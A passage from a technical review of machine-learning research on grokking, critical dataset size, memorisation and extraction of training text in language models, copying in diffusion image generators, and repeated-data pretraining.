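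In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables, including one for division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96 like the hours on a clock, so 98 becomes 1. Dividing 1 by 2 therefore gives 49, because twice 49 is 98. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, because division by zero is undefined. The network trained on a random half of the entries, and the other half were used for validation. It received each number as an unrelated symbol, so it could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the pattern of the answers.

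The network got almost all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the half of the table held out from training, it showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000, and it needed almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking". According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the team discovered it by accident after leaving a small network to train for much longer than usual.

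Because of this delay, early stopping would miss the general rule. In this run, the validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall for good. A developer who kept the parameters from the early low point would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The delay is longer when the training set holds a smaller share of the table. Power and colleagues measured this on a table that gives the result of combining any two reorderings of five objects. When the training set held around 25% to 30% of the entries, reducing that share by one percentage point raised the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, a training set five points smaller would take five to eight times as long. The networks still reached 100% accuracy on the missing entries, and the time they took to fit the training set hardly changed. With larger shares, training and validation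 accuracy rose closer together, so long delays are typical of datasets that are only just large enough for the network to generalise.

The networks needed less data for addition, where the order of the numbers doesn't matter, than for subtraction. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. Of the methods tried, weight decay reduced the data needed the most, by more than half compared with most of the alternatives. But the run with the million-step delay used no weight decay, which matters for the theories that followed.

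### The method inside a grokked network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted the training pairs quickly and generalised after about 10,000 passes through them. Its method resembles adding on a clock face with 113 marks:

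1. Turn each of the two numbers, a and b, into the position of a hand that moves k marks for every unit.
2. Combine the two positions into the position for a + b. The hand returns to the start after a full turn, so the wrapping-around happens by itself. The network stores positions as sines and cosines and combines them with school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This is 1 for the right answer and less for all the others.
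4. Repeat with several values of k and add up the scores.

One clock is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, since 8 × 14 = 112 is one mark short of a full turn of 113. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

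Nanda and colleagues tested this account by editing the network's output. When they removed the five frequencies, its performance fell to chance. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been adding small errors.

They then applied similar edits to versions of the network saved during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorising, and its answers did not rely on the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing those frequencies increasingly hurt its performance on the training pairs, which showed that the clock method was forming even though the unedited network's test loss stayed flat. From pass 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped only then.

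When Nanda and colleagues turned off weight decay and every other regulariser, their networks did not generalise. When they provided enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared. Their measurements could not have forecast the jump to generalisation, because they require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier versions.

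### Why more data makes memorising more expensive

Why would training replace memorised answers that are already right? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that two circuits compete inside the network. A circuit is an internal mechanism that turns inputs into answers. One circuit has memorised the training set and the other computes the general rule, and both give the right answer to every training example. The argument then runs as follows:

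1. The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. With 113 possible answers, a right answer that leads all the others by 5 gets a probability of 57%, and one that leads by 10 gets 99.5%. Larger logits therefore lower the loss even after every training answer is right.
2. Larger logits need larger weights, and weight decay penalises those. Training settles where the two pressures balance.
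3. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The network can reduce its total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.
4. Now add an example to the training set. The general circuit already gets it right, so its weights can stay as they are. The memorising circuit gets it wrong and needs extra weight to store the answer.
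5. The general circuit is therefore equally efficient at every dataset size, while the memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. The size at which they are equally efficient is the critical dataset size.

As an invented example, suppose that to reach a certain logit, the general circuit needs squared weights that add up to 600, and the memorising circuit needs 0.5 for each stored example. With 200 examples, the memorising circuit needs a total of 100, much less than the general circuit. With 4,000 examples, it needs 2,000, more than the general circuit. The critical dataset size is 1,200, where the two totals are equal. The description-length formula of Marty and colleagues has the same structure, with bits in place of squared weights.

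This explains why the network ends up with the general rule, but explaining the delay also requires assuming that the general circuit takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits whose strength could grow during training. When the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the general circuit was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both circuits grew at the same speed, there was no delay.

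The theory ranks circuits by efficiency, so an efficient shortcut such as "add 3" could displace memorised answers just as well as the intended rule could. The modular arithmetic experiments avoid this problem because the researchers pick training pairs at random from the whole table, so both numbers vary.

To measure efficiency directly, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels and others on enough data that nearly all of their output came from the clock method. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce the same logit, while the general ones did not, as predicted. Results varied a lot between runs with different random starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some general ones.

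### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory also predicted two effects that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported. One, which they called ungrokking, is that a network that has learned the general rule should go back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorising is then the more efficient solution again.

In one experiment, networks trained on the entire addition table until every answer was right, then continued training on only a small part of it. Accuracy on the rest of the table stayed high if that part was large enough. Below a narrow range of sizes, it fell to almost zero, even though the networks saw no new or conflicting examples and accuracy on the remaining training pairs stayed at 100%. Results were similar for many other arithmetic tables.

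Varying the strength of weight decay provided a stricter test. Changing the strength scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it should not affect which one has the smaller penalty, and the critical dataset size should stay the same. When Varma and colleagues plotted final accuracy against the number of remaining examples, the curves for different strengths almost coincided.

The second effect, semi-grokking, should occur near the critical size. The theory allowed for either one circuit dominating or a lasting mixture of the two, which would give middling accuracy. Out of 200 networks trained from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six ended in this mixed state, including one that settled at 83% accuracy on the test pairs. Many others stayed at a middling level for a long time before their accuracy changed. A network with 1,532 training pairs stayed at about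 55% accuracy for ten million passes and then rose to 100%.

The results are unusually good for a theory of generalisation, because the predictions came before the experiments and would have been surprising without the theory. They also showed that the critical dataset size is not a single number. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept" because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

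The theory also relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. This would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slow. The theory also does not explain why the general circuit takes longer to learn, or why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks.

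### How long the transition takes

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how several settings affect the delay. The study covered 384 combinations of settings for simple networks with two hidden layers, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Among the 297 runs that generalised, the number of training steps needed was roughly proportional to

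D^(−2.04) × λ^(−0.64) × η^(−0.50) × H^(−0.27)

Here D is the fraction of the table in the training set, λ the strength of weight decay, η the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) and H the width of the network. Doubling the fraction of data divides the time by about 4, since 2^2.04 is 4.1, while doubling the width divides it by only 1.2. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time.

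The power law for training time probably doesn't hold close to the critical dataset size. Kataria's smallest training sets contained 30% of the table. If the power law is extended slightly below that, going from 28% to 27% should add about 8% to the training time, whereas Power and colleagues found that a one-point reduction added 40% to 50%. They used a different table and network, so the comparison is rough. A power law also gives a finite training time for any dataset, however small, so it cannot represent a size below which the general rule never replaces memorisation.

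Kataria's results on weight decay seem to contradict Varma and colleagues. Nearly all the networks generalised with weight decay (λ) of 1.0 or more, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below about 1.0 the memorising solution is stable, so further training would not replace it. If so, weight decay determines whether a network switches from memorising to generalising at all, and a dataset large enough for the switch under strong weight decay may be too small under weak weight decay.

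The two findings can both be right, because Varma and colleagues asked which solution a network ends up with, while Kataria counted a network as a failure if it hadn't generalised after 150,000 steps. By Kataria's own formula, reducing λ from 1.0 to 0.1 makes the transition take 4.4 times as long. A network that needs 50,000 steps at the higher setting would need about 218,000 at the lower one, so Kataria would count it as a failure. The boundary was also not strict, since all five networks in one set of repeat runs with λ at 0.3 generalised, after an average of about 1,400 steps. Testing the conjecture would require much longer runs at low values of λ, especially with datasets near the critical size.

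Other evidence suggests that the boundary reflects training speed. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, also found that networks needed a minimum strength of weight decay, but put it at about 0.016 for a small transformer, some 60 times lower than Kataria's figure. The same procedure gave a minimum of 0.051 for a simple network without attention and 0.014 for Mamba, another modern design. When Verma pooled four arithmetic operations and trained for a fixed 10,000 passes, the estimate for the small transformer fell to 0.008. The minimum varies so much that it is of little use as a general constant. Weight decay can also be too strong. At a value of 10, the transformer's attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the input, all became identical and the transformer failed to generalise.

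Verma also found a result that neither theory predicts. Only 16 of 20 transformers trained for 20,000 passes on a fixed half of the table still generalised at the end. In one that Verma followed closely, test accuracy fell from near its maximum to 46%. If the dataset is above the critical size, the general rule should remain more efficient than memorisation, so something other than the relative efficiency of the two circuits must have affected these networks late in training.

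### Whether larger models need more data

Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about how model size affects the critical dataset size. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of different widths on addition modulo 113. A model of width 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 pairs, while one of width 32 needed about 4,000. Larger models could also memorise more random answers. Combining the two trends gives four kinds of outcome.

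| Width | Training pairs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,000 | Memorised some pairs, then partly learned the rule |
| 32 | 2,600 | Memorised all the pairs and never generalised |
| 32 | 3,000 | Memorised all the pairs, then partly generalised |
| 64 | 3,000 | Memorised all the pairs, then generalised almost perfectly |

The smallest model can't store all the answers, so it can reduce its loss further only by learning some of the rule. A larger model can store them all, so it no longer needs the rule to reduce its loss. A still larger model can fit the data more efficiently by learning the rule than by memorising. When the dataset is small enough, increasing the model's size therefore produces double descent.

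Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, found instead that larger models needed more data. They trained one-layer transformers to classify IMDB film reviews. To produce grokking, they multiplied the usual starting weights by ten and used weak weight decay. In one run, test accuracy stayed near chance (50%) for about 350,000 steps before jumping to about 87%. Across widths from 16 to 256, wider models needed a larger share of the reviews to reach high accuracy.

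Several differences could explain the conflict. Modular addition has a short, exact rule, whereas no rule classifies every film review correctly, and a larger model may have more ways to fit the remaining errors. The large starting weights may also matter, because weight decay takes time to shrink them. If training ends before then, a model may seem to need more data when it only needed more time. Neither study varied the task and the starting weights separately, so they don't show which matters more. For arithmetic, Kataria's results also favour larger models, though only slightly.

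A network with enough capacity to memorise its training set does not always do so first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found that small transformers learned modular division with no delay even when they could have stored the whole training set. They attribute this to the relative speeds of memorising and generalising. For each model size, they measured how long a network took to fit random labels containing the same amount of information as the training set, and how long it took to generalise on the real task. Larger models did both faster, but their memorising time fell more steeply. Grokking, or delayed generalisation, began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising.

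Across ten prime moduli, the order of the crossing points almost perfectly matched the order of the model sizes at which grokking began, with a correlation of 0.988, though grokking began at about a third fewer parameters than predicted. Song and Ye then extended their formulas to larger tables, always using half the entries for training. The formulas predicted that for primes above about 168, no model of any size would consistently show a delay. They found five exceptions between 173 and 191, but none among the primes 193, 197 and 199, where the training sets contain around 19,000 pairs. At every model size they tried there, at least one run in ten showed no delay, meaning that the network learned the rule before it had finished memorising.

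### When a middling dataset is fastest

On arithmetic tables, more data nearly always reduced the training needed before a model generalised. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) describes tasks where more data helped only up to a point. In one, a transformer received two strings of five DNA letters and had to produce a six-by-six table of scores for aligning them, in which each score depends on its neighbours. An answer counted as correct only if all 36 scores were right. The researchers tried dataset sizes from 200 to 100,000, and the models needed the fewest training updates to reach high accuracy on new strings at an intermediate size. Three-digit multiplication showed no comparable slowdown, as extra examples helped at first and then made little difference.

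To look for the cause, So and colleagues used simpler tasks, in which each cell in a row of 20 is either 0 or 1 and a fixed rule determines the next row. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. The model saw a random starting row and had to produce the next eight. Larger datasets again slowed learning under Rule 90, but under Rule 110 the number of updates levelled off.

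Under Rule 90, one neighbour alone gives no information about the result if the rows are random. In a small sample, however, one neighbour will by luck predict the result slightly better than chance. So and colleagues argue that these chance correlations give training an easy first step towards the full rule, and that they weaken as the dataset grows.

The researchers tested this by adding clues on purpose. If 13 to 15 of the 20 starting cells are 1, guessing the opposite of the left neighbour gives the right next state about 70% of the time. At larger dataset sizes, models trained on such rows needed substantially fewer updates to learn Rule 90, as measured on ordinary random rows. In a separate test, the researchers removed the single-neighbour clues from the first step of a 2,000-row dataset, and models took longer on average to fit it. The imperfect clues thus helped models learn the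 intended rule, whereas the grass behind the cows could keep a network from learning their shape. One difference is that guessing from the Rule 90 clues still produces many errors, which only the full rule can remove.

So and colleagues have not measured similar clues in the DNA task, so the explanation there is less certain. Another possible cause is that individual examples become harder to fit as the dataset grows. When the researchers attached a random four-bit code to each DNA example, the models took longer to memorise the codes in larger datasets. With larger datasets, the models also learned the score tables before they had memorised the much shorter codes, which is the reverse of the order in grokking.

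These results concern the number of updates, not final accuracy. They do not contradict the idea of a critical dataset size, but they show that the smallest dataset from which a model learns the general rule, the one that needs the fewest updates and the largest available can be three different sizes.

### What carries over to large models

The long delay in grokking is partly a product of the experimental set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks, by controlling the size of the starting weights. A network with very large starting weights memorises quickly, but weight decay then takes a long time to shrink the weights to the range where the network generalises. Developers of large models have no reason to start training this way, and they usually use several regularisers and far more data. Grokking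 is therefore not a reason to expect that a language model which has stopped improving will suddenly generalise if it is trained for longer.

The sharp threshold may not carry over to language tasks either. Zhu and colleagues found that the transition was smoother on film reviews than on modular addition. On Yelp reviews, cutting the training set to a tenth of its size lowered performance by only about 5%. Varma and colleagues offer a reason. In modular arithmetic, a network has an inefficient memorising solution and an efficient general one, with nothing in between. A language model needs separate circuits for skills such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and each circuit has its own efficiency and learning speed. Efficiency is also harder to define for a language model, since no circuit gets every training example right.

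If different skills require different amounts of a model's resources, the size of the whole dataset is a poor guide to whether the model will learn a rule for any one of them. A collection of a trillion words may include millions of examples of how to form a plural and only a dozen of how to convert between two obscure units. The model could then learn a rule for the plurals and memorise the conversions, as one would expect from Feldman's argument about rare cases. These experiments don't establish how many examples a large model would need to learn a skill, but they do support the idea that memorising each new example takes additional resources unless a rule the model has learned already covers it.

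Competition between skills could also raise the threshold. Huang and colleagues trained models on modular addition together with a second task that required only memorising facts. The models' accuracy on new sums stayed near zero until they were about 1,570 times larger than a model that needed to learn only addition. When the two tasks were given separate parts of the network, the ability to add appeared sooner. Language models must also store many facts while learning general skills, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason some abilities appear only in large models.

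## 2023 onwards: how much generative models store, and what repeated data does

The networks in the arithmetic experiments could only output a number, so researchers had to infer from other evidence whether a network had memorised its training examples. A generative model produces text or images, and it can reproduce a whole training example, including any personal details in it, such as a phone number. Memorisation is therefore easier to observe in a generative model than in a classifier, and it can do more harm.

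### Extracting training text

Language models learn by predicting each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measures how much of its training text a model can reproduce. The researchers tested GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from its training data, an 825 GB text collection called the Pile. They gave a model the beginning of a passage and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. They counted a passage as extractable if the model's next 50 tokens, about 25 words, matched the original exactly.

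Each tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share of passages by 19 percentage points. The share also rose with prompt length, and roughly with the logarithm of the number of times a passage appeared in the Pile. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450.

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as its length. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the older model GPT-2 gave the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159", but the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159". Failing to extract something from a model is therefore weak evidence that the model has not stored it.

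Carlini and colleagues had deliberately filled their main sample with duplicated passages, so its percentages are much higher than the rate for the whole Pile. The largest model reproduced the endings of 7% of randomly chosen 1,000-token passages, and the smallest reproduced the endings of 4%. From these experiments, the team estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

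### Producing a string and having stored it

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that producing a string doesn't prove that a model memorised it. A model can write "cat" a thousand times because the prompt asked it to, and a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum it has never seen.

Carlini and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different text, and it completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of its completions came from memorisation. Such a comparison corrects the overall estimate of memorisation, but it doesn't measure how much a model has stored about any one passage.

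Morris and colleagues measure that in bits. If a model gives a string the probability p, a standard compression method can encode the string in about log₂(1/p) bits, so a string the model expects takes few bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language:

unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model alone − bits needed with both models

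With both models available, the encoder uses whichever gives the string the higher probability, so the result is never negative.

One of their examples is the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" The answer has 31 digits, which would take about 103 bits to encode if every digit were unpredictable. Suppose the trained model is almost certain of the answer, but a reference model that can calculate powers needs only 3 bits to encode it. The unintended memorisation is then at most 3 bits. If the 31 digits were a random account number, the reference model would need the full 103 bits, and nearly all of them would count as memorised.

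The result depends on the choice of reference. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger collection that included the smaller models' training data. The reference models may have stored some of the same passages, in which case the measure misses part of the memorisation.

### Capacity in bits

Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by using data with nothing to generalise from. They generated strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. Because the tokens are random, any reduction in the bits needed to encode a string using the trained model must come from memorisation.

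The experiments used models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and datasets of increasing size. Models with enough capacity stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, enough to store about 36,000 strings. Across the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not store training data. These figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store a dataset. For comparison, Cover's capacity of two labelled points per weight amounts to two bits per weight.

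At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 TB. It could store roughly 0.05% of that text, or about 0.002 bits per token. Such a model can't store all its training data, but 3.6 GB is the size of about 7,000 novels at half a megabyte each, so it has plenty of room to store some passages in full.

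This calculation extrapolates a long way, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity only on models at least 400 times smaller than the one in the example. The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, but they used it only to test a related formula for predicting how well an outsider could tell whether a passage was in the training data.

The estimate that GPT-Neo memorised at least 1% of the Pile is compatible with these figures, even though 1% of 825 GB is about 8 GB and 6 billion parameters should hold only 2.7 GB. A good language model can compress English to around one bit per character, an eighth of its size on disk, which would reduce the 8 GB to about 1 GB. The model also needs to store a duplicated passage only once.

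### What happens when the data exceed capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text, after removing duplicates. Small models memorised more as the dataset grew, until the dataset exceeded their capacity. Unintended memorisation then fell, and performance on new text, which had been getting worse, improved rapidly. This pattern is called double descent, and error on new text peaks where the information in the data matches the model's capacity. One explanation they offer is that a model with no room to store examples separately has to use patterns that many of them share.

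Running out of capacity to store the training data can't be the only reason models generalise, because Varma and colleagues' arithmetic networks switched to the general rule when they could still have stored every training pair.

Extraction tests can overestimate or underestimate how much a model has memorised. On the largest text datasets, the models completed training passages almost exactly as often as passages outside the training data, so generalisation could explain all the successful extractions. On smaller datasets, the researchers could in some cases identify training examples from the model's loss with a score of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5, even though the model reproduced none of them.

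### Image generators learn to draw before they copy

Most image generators are diffusion models. In training, the computer adds random noise to pictures, and a network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

For a finite set of training pictures, the function that minimises a diffusion model's training loss has an exact formula. This function moves each noisy image towards the training pictures it could have come from, and ends at a copy of one of them. A classifier can fit its training data perfectly and still work well on new data, but a diffusion model that did so would only reproduce its training pictures. Yet many large diffusion models mostly produce new pictures, even when they have enough parameters to memorise the training set.

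Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that the explanation lies largely in the order of learning. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. A generated face counted as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from the second nearest. In a network with 4 million parameters, the two stages began at about

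good images: 100,000 training steps

copying: 300 × n training steps

where n is the number of training images. With 1,000 images, copying begins at about 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 at about 3 million. With fewer than about 330, it begins before the images are good.

This is why early stopping works. A developer with 10,000 images can stop almost anywhere between 100,000 and 3 million steps and get good new faces without copying the training images. Adding images widens this interval, so the exact stopping point matters less. With a large enough dataset, the network can't represent the copying solution, and stopping early becomes unnecessary.

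Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time to copying grew in proportion to n, the number of training images, even when they used the whole training set at every step. Each image then came up equally often in every experiment, so the delay can't be explained by each image coming up less often in a larger set.

A better explanation is that gradient descent learns shared patterns first, as in the experiments with wrong labels. With n training images, a correction that helps with only one face affects 1/n of the average loss, so learning it takes about n times as many steps. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the same two timescales exactly for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. Neural networks also tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones, and the function that copies the training images is jagged, with a sharp feature for each image.

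In grokking, the order is reversed, so whether to stop early depends on which solution a network learns faster.

For language models, early stopping gives less protection. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) reported that they memorise rare sequences early in training, even when the model is much smaller than its training data, and that neither early stopping nor dropout prevents this. Only differentially private training removed the problem completely, though it reduced performance somewhat. The image experiments are also limited, because they used networks with up to 16 million parameters and mainly plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train diffusion models with Adam, a faster method. In tests on artificial data, Adam produced the same two stages in far fewer steps.

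### Theory of copying, agreement and missing factors

Another test for copying is to train two generators on separate sets of images and start both from the same noise. If each has memorised its own set, they will produce different pictures. In a 2024 experiment on faces, the two generators produced nearly identical pictures once the datasets were large enough. In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) asked what such agreement proves.

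They analysed a very simple generator, which learns only how strongly the numbers in its training examples vary together. Each example consists of d numbers, mostly noise, with one main factor that affects many of them at once, as the lighting does in a photograph. For large d, the average similarity between an output and its closest training example, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about

√(2 × ln n / n)

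This is 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.12 for 1,000, so copying falls quickly as examples are added, and the size of the images makes little difference. Agreement between separately trained models requires more examples, a number comparable to d. With negligible regularisation, the formula gives a similarity of 0.72 between the two models' outputs when n equals d, and above 0.9 when n is four times d.

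The models learn nothing about the main factor, however, until n exceeds d/β², where β is the factor's strength relative to the noise. Past that threshold, they abruptly begin to recover it. For a weak factor with β = 0.5, the threshold is 4d. Just below it, two models agree to more than 90%, yet both have missed the most important pattern in the data. Maillard and Goldt found that diffusion models trained on real images also come to agree before they recover the main factors. Agreement between models is therefore good evidence that they aren't copying, but weaker evidence that they have learned everything important.

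A generator this simple can't store thousands of separate pictures as a deep network can, so its formula for copying doesn't apply to real image generators. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, tested deep networks on several image datasets and found that they copied training pictures when the dataset was small and generated new images when it was large. At sizes in between, some outputs matched no training picture, but the model repeatedly generated near-identical versions of them. Pham compares this to an overloaded associative memory, a network that retrieves the stored pattern closest to its input and starts to blend patterns when it holds too many.

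In Pham's experiments, larger networks needed more training images to avoid copying. Bonnaire and colleagues found that network size had little effect if training stopped as soon as the generated images were good, because larger networks began producing good images sooner and also began copying sooner. Training for longer raised the number of images needed to avoid copying. Differences in training time may explain part of the disagreement, and no single number of images per parameter will be safe for every training run.

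### Several passes over the same text

Until recently, developers of large language models usually trained them on each text once. That is becoming harder. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power spent on pretraining, the main stage of training on general text, grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3% a year. The alternative is to train on the same text several times.

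Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out what repetition costs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss on held-out text only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. They summarised their results in a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

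effective data = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Here U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first.

| Passes over the data | Equivalent amount of fresh data |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times U |
| 16 | 10.5 times U |
| 40 | 14.9 times U |
| No limit | 16 times U |

According to the formula, extra passes over the data eventually stop helping but never make the model worse. Some of the models got worse with too many passes, but Muennighoff and colleagues left this out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it.

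Kim and colleagues directly studied harmful levels of repetition, training models on 200 million tokens with no limit on computing. With the usual settings, too many passes over the data raised the loss on held-out text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. A possible reason is that the larger model could store the whole dataset. If each token carries about 5 bits, the dataset contains about 1 billion bits, roughly a fifth of the model's capacity at the 3.6 bits per parameter estimated by Morris and colleagues. By contrast, the 8.7-billion-parameter model of Muennighoff and colleagues was trained on 44 billion tokens, which even at 3 bits per token contain over four times as much information as it could store.

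Much stronger weight decay made larger models do better again. Developers commonly use a value of 0.1, but the best setting was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. Kim and colleagues estimated from the trend that the loss would approach 3.43 as the model grew without limit. That loss is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 31 equally likely tokens.

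Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked even better. Three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Large groups did best when their members made more passes over the data with less weight decay, so each member overfitted more than the best single model. Averaging reduces variance, which offsets some of the extra overfitting. Kim and colleagues estimate that combining all their methods reduces the data needed by a factor of 5.17. They also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, which kept 83% of the benefit.

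### The price of each extra pass

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, replaced the idea of fading usefulness with an explicit cost. In the simplest version of their formula, repeated text lowers the loss just as fresh text would, but also adds a penalty of

P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P measures how prone the training method is to overfitting. Doubling the model, halving the data or doubling the number of repeats each doubles the penalty. A more detailed version fits better, and in it each additional pass does more damage than the one before.

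They then trained the models that different formulas recommended for the same 250 million tokens and amount of computing. The older formula of Muennighoff and colleagues recommended 500 million parameters and seven passes over the data, which gave a perplexity of 23.9. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty, so lower is better. The new formula recommended 700 million parameters and five passes, which gave 22.9.

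This contradicts the earlier advice to favour smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the single-pass formula that Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from another group's experiments for their 2023 analysis. The formula explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass results. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted it to those results, it explained 99%, and the two analyses agreed.

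Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, but it made models worse when they saw each text only once. Strong weight decay is therefore useful only when a developer has enough computing power for many passes or a large model. The experiments covered models of up to about a billion parameters and up to 16 passes, and Lovelace and colleagues don't claim that the fitted numbers hold beyond that.

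The number of useful passes also depends on the batch size and the way the text is presented, which they held fixed. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, varied both while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens. Each cell below gives the lowest loss on held-out text, then the number of passes that produced it.

| Training method | 64 sequences per batch | 512 sequences per batch |
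|---|---|---|
| Same sequences in the same order every pass | 3.011, 16 passes | 3.205, 8 passes |
| Same sequences in a new order | 2.977, 20 passes | 3.124, 8 passes |
| Documents cut and joined into new sequences | 2.971, 24 passes | 3.064, 24 passes |
| New sequences, plus shared and decayed word tables | 2.946, 32 passes | 3.030, 28 passes |

The last row refers to the tables that turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into tokens. Sharing one table for both did little by itself, but applying weight decay to it helped. Small batches probably help because updates based on fewer examples are noisier, making it harder for the model to settle on a solution fitted to individual passages. At the better batch size, the weight decay that was best for one pass remained best throughout, so stronger weight decay partly substitutes for other forms of regularisation. However, small batches are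 slow. Min estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens this way could take more than 20 years.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, instead regularised the input by training the model on copies of each text with random tokens hidden, alongside ordinary training. A model can memorise what follows a rare name in a passage. Hiding the name in some copies forces the model to use the rest of the sentence. Added to strong weight decay, the method helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data, and the gain was larger for larger models.

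Diffusion models for text, which learn by filling in hidden tokens, had seemed to make better use of limited data than ordinary language models. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, most of this advantage came from regularising the ordinary models too weakly. With a weight decay of 0.1, the loss was 3.60 for diffusion models and 3.88 for ordinary ones. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the small remaining difference doesn't show which is better.

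### Removing duplicates

Training for several passes over a dataset repeats every text equally often, but text collected from the web also repeats some passages far more often than others. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) reported in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that one 61-word sentence occurred more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages.

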